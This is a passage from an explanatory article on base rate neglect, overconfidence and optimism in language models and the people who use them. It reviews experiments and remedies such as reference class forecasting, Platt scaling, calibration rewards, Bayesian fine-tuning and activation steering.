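One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, strongly influenced this result. Many people seem to have confused this with Bitcoin's price and answered far too low, so the biased assistant's high numbers helped. The table shows the errors with and without that question, scaled to be comparable across questions.

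| Measure | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error based on medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error based on medians, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant reduced the average error but nearly doubled the error based on medians. This can happen if the assistant prevents wild guesses but makes ordinary ones less accurate. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and five people guess 80, 90, 110, 120 and 5,000. Their average error is 992, but their median guess is 10 too high. If the assistant persuades all five to say 200, the average error falls to 100, but the median guess is now 100 too high.

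The same assistant can therefore help people who know little about a question and harm an organization that combines many people's forecasts. The experiment doesn't show whether either assistant was better than none, because every group had a chatbot. It also can't separate the effects of base rate neglect from those of overconfidence, since the biased assistant had instructions to show both.

### Is over-reliance a form of base rate neglect?

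Over-reliance means accepting a system's suggestions without enough scrutiny. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) argue that over-reliance is often base rate neglect. They compare the AI system to the witness in the taxi problem.

One of their examples is a company that wants to know whether a new manager will stay for three years. Suppose 20% of managers in the field do, and a system predicts "will stay" for 80% of those who stay and 20% of those who leave. The prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so a manager predicted to stay has a 50% chance of staying. A user who hears that the system is 80% accurate and concludes that the manager has an 80% chance of staying gives the prior a weight of 0.

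This argument fits systems that give a yes-or-no signal with known error rates. It fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot's estimate may already include the base rate. If an estimate of 50% already reflects the fact that few managers stay, a user would be right to accept it, and adjusting for that fact again would give 20%, which is too low. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose a way to test their idea but haven't yet reported an experiment.

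Users can also neglect a different base rate, which is how often the system is right about the kind of question they are asking. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 2024 models in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. When they prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to express its certainty, it answered 67% of the questions in an English test correctly, and 64% of the answers it worded with strong certainty were correct. Confident wording was therefore almost no evidence that an answer was right, so a user should have kept to the base rate of about two in three.

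Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. People saw hard trivia questions with only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by how often the models' strongly worded answers were wrong. This put the risk of relying on a wrong answer at 7% in English and 12% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and at 25% and 55% for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

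Relying on a confident answer can be reasonable. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, which is good enough for trivia. People also never saw the full answers, so they couldn't reject implausible ones.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, secretly controlling whether a chatbot gave the right answer to puzzles that have a tempting wrong one. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), people who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than unaided people when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

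If those effects stay the same, a chatbot raises accuracy on average when it is right more than 15/40, or 37.5%, of the time. Most current models score well above that on familiar puzzles. But a model can be right 90% of the time overall and still be wrong about most questions of one kind, and its users will do worse on those questions. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who trusted technology more followed wrong answers more often, and that people who enjoy thinking hard rejected more of them.

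People don't always follow a model they trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the three conditions.

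### Can a bias grow as it passes between people and AI?

A bias could also grow if people's judgments train an AI system and the system's answers then influence people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 people. The experiments used image classifiers, simple programs and an image generator, but no chatbots.

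In one experiment, 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers said "more sad" 65% of the time. On each trial, new participants then judged a set of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's went from 50% "more sad" at the start to 61% in the last block of trials. When people saw other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow.

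The classifier amplified the bias because it had to pick one answer for each set. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Since the sets gave no clue to their labels, this was the most accurate policy, right 53% of the time. A system that reported a 53% probability would not have exaggerated the bias. A chatbot that says "your plan will work" whenever success is slightly more likely than failure would have the same problem.

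Another experiment used a program that overestimated the share of dots moving to the right by 25 percentage points. In each of 30 rounds, people gave their own estimate before seeing the program's. Their estimates averaged 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 in earlier rounds without the program. An accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although both programs had influenced them equally.

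These effects on people's own judgments seem to conflict with the Behavioural Insights Team's finding that the chatbot's influence disappeared in follow-up questions. Repetition may explain the difference. Glickman and Sharot's participants made dozens or hundreds of similar judgments, while people in the Behavioural Insights Team's study faced each bias only once with the chatbot's help. Regular chatbot users may be closer to Glickman and Sharot's participants, but nobody appears to have tested whether these users' own forecasts become more optimistic over months.

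### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from how much information the model had compared with the user. Pip had a roughly correct figure for how many babies are born each day, which most people didn't know. In the Nvidia experiment, ChatGPT had no current market data, so it could offer little more than past trends, which it presented confidently.

The source of the evidence also matters. The taxi question supplied reliable figures for both routes, while the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' game chose every new piece of evidence after hearing the user's theory. Asking a model to assess a business plan falls somewhere in between, because the plan contains some facts but usually not the failure rate of similar businesses.

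Whether a model seems to help can also depend on the comparison group. ChatGPT looked harmful compared with a conversation with colleagues, while GPT-4 Turbo looked helpful compared with a chatbot that refused to forecast. Neither comparison shows how people would have done with a search engine or a few minutes to think.

None of these experiments compared people's forecasts with and without a model for their own projects, where Buehler and colleagues found the planning fallacy. In their studies, people were not optimistic about how long others would take, so a model could help by estimating as an outsider would. But if it bases its estimate on the user's description of the plan, it may leave out the same delays the user did.

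## What reduces these errors?

No single remedy corrects all of these errors. If a model recalls the wrong base rate, it needs the correct one, but a model that ignores a base rate already in the prompt needs to use it in a calculation. Asking about both an outcome and its opposite removes overclaiming, but correcting optimism or overconfidence requires a record of actual outcomes. Training can also improve a model's probability estimates, though few experiments have tested whether the improvement extends to new kinds of task.

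### Supplying a base rate and calculating with it

When the prompt states the base rate, changing one word can be enough to make a model use it. Li and Rui got this result in the Jason test by replacing "indicate" with "compute". Replacing "probability" with "posterior probability" or "posterior" also worked. These words are common in statistics exercises, so they may lead the model to write out a calculation instead of judging by resemblance.

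Rewording helped much less when GPT-4o had to recall the base rate. In the question about Adam, the graduate student, its answers mentioned Bayes' rule but kept relying on resemblance until the last of Li and Rui's four rewordings. Even then, it calculated with a base rate that was several times too high.

An example shows why supplying the base rate and asking for a calculation are different remedies. Suppose 3% of graduate students study agricultural and veterinary science, and Adam's description is five times as likely for one of them as for another student. The table shows the probability a model would give that Adam studies this field, depending on the base rate it uses and its prior weight. GPT-4o had a prior weight of 0.1 for the stereotyped computer scientist.

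| Base rate | Prior weight 0.1 | Prior weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model recalls 20% | 81% | 56% |
| Prompt supplies 3% | 78% | 13% |

The correct answer is 13%, but a model that calculates perfectly from the wrong base rate gives an answer four times too high. Supplying the right base rate barely helps if the model gives it almost no weight.

Newer models can use supplied figures very well if they reason before answering. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases and asked how likely a new case was to have a positive outcome. In the simplest versions, the model could find the answer by counting cases in the table. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors that affected a decision, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. Sonnet and Gemini did make such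 errors when each case had five features, mainly because their probability estimates were wrong.

GPT-5.5 made poor decisions even in the simple versions with reasoning turned off. But these tables contained no vivid description to distract from the numbers, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on the Jason test. Reasoning also can't supply a figure the model lacks.

### Reference class forecasting

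For a project, the missing base rate is usually how long similar projects took or how much they cost. Reference class forecasting is a method for finding and using that figure. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and Flyvbjerg later developed it for large construction projects. The forecaster picks a group of similar finished projects, compares their results with their original estimates, and adjusts the new estimate for the difference.

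Suppose a company expects to move its customer records to new software in 10 weeks. It finds ten similar moves and divides the time each one took by the time planned. The results, in order, are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0. The median is 1.4, so a realistic forecast is 14 weeks. Eight of the ten moves took no more than 1.8 times as long as planned, so the company should allow 18 weeks if it wants about an 80% chance of finishing on time.

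This correction depends only on the earlier estimates and the results, so it works whether those estimates were sincerely optimistic or deliberately low. It also doesn't require anyone to list everything that could go wrong this time.

The base rate depends on the comparison group. A restaurant owner could compare her plan with all new restaurants in the city or only with those run by experienced chefs. The smaller group may be more relevant, but it contains fewer cases. It is safer to choose the group before looking at the survival rates, because an owner who sees them first can pick the group with the highest rate.

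A language model could help by searching a company's records for comparable projects. Relying on examples from its training text is riskier, since that text may cover successful projects more than failed ones. The past estimates should also come from the same source as the new one. GPT-5.6 Sol typically finished its own tasks in about a third of the time it predicted, so multiplying its forecasts by 1.4 because people's projects run late would make them less accurate.

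### Asking about an outcome and its opposite

Overclaiming is easier to correct because it doesn't take any information about past results. Suppose a model gives a project a 70% chance of success and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance of failure. These add up to 115%. The second answer implies a 55% chance of success, so the midpoint is:

(70 + 55) ÷ 2 = 62.5%

If the model overclaims equally on both questions, the corrected probabilities are 62.5% for success and 37.5% for failure.

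The midpoint doesn't correct consistent optimism. If only half of such projects succeed, 62.5% is still 12.5 points too high.

The two questions should go in separate conversations. If the model's first answer of 70% is in the same conversation, the model may subtract it from 100 and answer 30%. The two answers will then look consistent, but the first will still be too high.

Averaging several models' answers has a similar limitation, because it cancels only the errors they don't share. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all predicted the same result, success or failure, for 87% of programming tasks before starting them. Those shared predictions were right 13% of the time.

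### Warnings and instructions to be rational

A user could also tell the model to avoid the bias. Cho and Koshiyama tried this in OptimismBench by warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and telling it to correct for that. The model's average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%.

Cho and Koshiyama concluded that the warning removed about a third of GPT-5.4's 10-point Skew, but they reported the change in its average estimate, not in Skew, which measures overclaiming. The average before the warning is almost the same as the model's midpoint of 49.4%, so the warning probably made the model's estimates less optimistic without necessarily making them more consistent. Nobody knows how often the outcomes in these scenarios happen, so the lower estimates could be more accurate or less.

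A warning can also lower estimates that were already correct. To test whether the model is correcting an error or following a hint, researchers could tell it that AI systems are often too pessimistic. If its estimates then rise by about 3.6 points, the model is moving them in whichever direction the warning suggests.

Bini and colleagues told twelve models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility, a standard theory of rational choice. This raised the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs by about 3 percentage points, a gain that was only marginally significant. Some questions tested for base rate neglect, but the published average also covers nine other errors.

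More detailed advice did not help on three questions about choosing between gambles. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no clear benefit. Adding a summary of common human mistakes, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hurts performance. The summary may also have prompted the models to repeat the mistakes it described.

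*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of debiasing prompts depends on the bias. In three models, the prompts greatly reduced the tendency to choose the first option in a list, but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on questions about judgment biases such as anchoring.

### Looking for bugs

For predictions of success, a more specific instruction worked better. Kaddour and colleagues told the agent reviewing a finished patch to look for bugs and ways the patch could fail before estimating the probability that it was correct. The table compares this with an ordinary review. The last two columns show how much the average estimate fell for patches that worked and for patches that didn't.

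| Model | Calibration error, ordinary review | Calibration error, bug-finding review | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42 points | 30 points | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 points | 53 points | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 points | 24 points | 8 points | 16 points |

In one case, a small patch failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success because it looked like the existing code. The bug-finding reviewer had noticed that a later step would drop the new information from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

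On average, the prompt made GPT less confident but no better at telling good patches from bad ones, even though examples like this suggest that it helps the model discover errors. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for both kinds of patch. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed patches, which is more useful, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. The extra checking also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

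A simpler method was to take the lower of two estimates, one from before the attempt and one from an ordinary review afterward. This reduced GPT's calibration error from 42 points to 32 and Claude's from 37 to 31.

### Recalibrating from a record of results

If a model is consistently overconfident, its user can correct its estimates without changing the model, a method called recalibration. In its simplest form, the user collects all the past cases in which the model gave, say, an 80% chance of success and counts how many succeeded. If 40% did, the user treats the model's next 80% estimate as 40%.

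There may be too few past cases at each percentage to do this reliably, so statisticians usually fit a curve. A common method, called Platt scaling, can take this form:

recalibrated log odds = A × stated log odds + B

A and B take the values that best fit past results. If A is below 1, it makes extreme estimates more moderate, and if B is negative, it lowers every estimate. With A = 0.5 and B = −1.12, for example, a stated 90% becomes 49%, 73% becomes 35%, and 50% becomes 25%.

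Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, which reduced its calibration error from 42 points to 1. With the bug-finding prompt, the error was 30 points. But they don't describe testing the correction on separate tasks. A curve fitted to 100 results usually matches those results better than new ones, so the error in practice would probably be larger than 1 point.

A low calibration error also doesn't mean that the estimates identify which patches will work. GPT's ordinary reviews were little better than guessing at telling successes from failures. Platt scaling never reverses the order of two estimates unless A is negative, so recalibration doesn't fix this. After recalibration, a user could predict how many of the next 100 patches will work but would still have little idea which ones to check.

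The record has to come from the same model doing similar tasks. In Suvarna and colleagues' easier set of tasks, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by about 38 points. Subtracting 38 points from GLM-5.2's prediction of 86% would give 48%, but GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks. For the same reason, a new version of a model may need its own record. A programming agent can build a record in days, but checking a forecast that a restaurant will last five years takes five years.

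Recalibration can also fail to correct optimism if the record mixes good and bad outcomes. Suppose that when a model gives a 60% probability, good outcomes happen 50% of the time and bad ones 70%. If the record contains equal numbers of each, events with a 60% forecast happen 60% of the time, and recalibration leaves the forecast unchanged. Fitting separate calibration curves for good and bad outcomes would solve this.

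### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Developers can also train a model to give better probabilities. Because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward admitting doubt, *Beyond Binary Rewards* subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.20. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36, the highest average possible for that answer.

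The model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, since that earns 0. When its stated confidence is accurate, its average reward is the square of its chance of being right, so it does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being correct.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the new reward, the calibration error was 3 points, compared with 37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty helped far less, reducing its error only to 34 points.

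Part of this remedy's gain carried over to new kinds of question. On six other datasets, including trivia, math and science, the error was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with the ordinary one. The new reward also reduced overclaiming. When the model gave several answers to the same question, only one of which could be right, its confidence in them added up to about 100% on the training task. On other tasks the total was above 100%, but closer to it than after ordinary training. The experiments didn't test base rate neglect or optimism.

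Better probabilities don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose a false hail warning costs $2,000 and a missed hailstorm costs $8,000. A warning is worthwhile if the chance of hail is above 20%. A forecaster can fail by estimating 10% when the true chance is 30%, or by correctly estimating 30% but not issuing a warning.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on problems of this kind, using data tables, weather forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the model's probabilities more accurate, but its decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but barely changed its probabilities. Splitting the training examples between the two goals improved both.

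These gains carried over to costs the model hadn't seen in training, and some carried over to clinical problems with an added option to defer the decision. Sun and colleagues did not determine whether training on one subject, such as weather, would help with another.

### Training on Bayesian examples

Another approach is to train a model on the answers that an ideal user of Bayes' rule would give. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) uses a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, then sees which one the customer prefers. It has to work out how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this training often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest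 flight.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. One learned from a customer's true choices, and the other from the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule. The program was sometimes wrong, since a few choices can't fully reveal a customer's preferences, but its recommendations always followed from the evidence so far. The version trained on those recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The original model did little better than chance (33%).

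Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the models only on flights, changing the order of the evidence or making some of the customer's choices random. Qiu concludes that models can also apply what they learn from such examples to new domains. But the flight tests don't measure base rate neglect, because none of them changes how common each preference is among customers. A version with mostly thrifty customers in one condition and mostly hurried ones in another would directly measure how much weight the models give to base rates.

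### Adjusting a model's internal activity

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce biases through activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity without retraining it. They ran Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it, and calculated the average difference in each model's internal activity between the two. They then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the model's activity while it answered questions.

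Steering reduced the bias scores by 26% to 32%, but most of the effect wasn't specific to the bias. Subtracting a random pattern of activity worked nearly as well, with a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Patterns calculated for one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Steering may therefore disrupt the model's usual answers more than it corrects a particular error. Steering against judgment biases also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other benchmarks by 19 points, though Llama's hardly changed.

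The adjustment might even worsen base rate neglect. The prompt that Huang and colleagues treated as encouraging judgment biases stated that similar past cases often predict future performance. Their adjustment steered the model toward the opposing prompt, which stated that such cases don't reliably do so. But using a base rate requires relying on similar past cases. Running the Jason test with and without the adjustment would show whether it lowers the prior weight.
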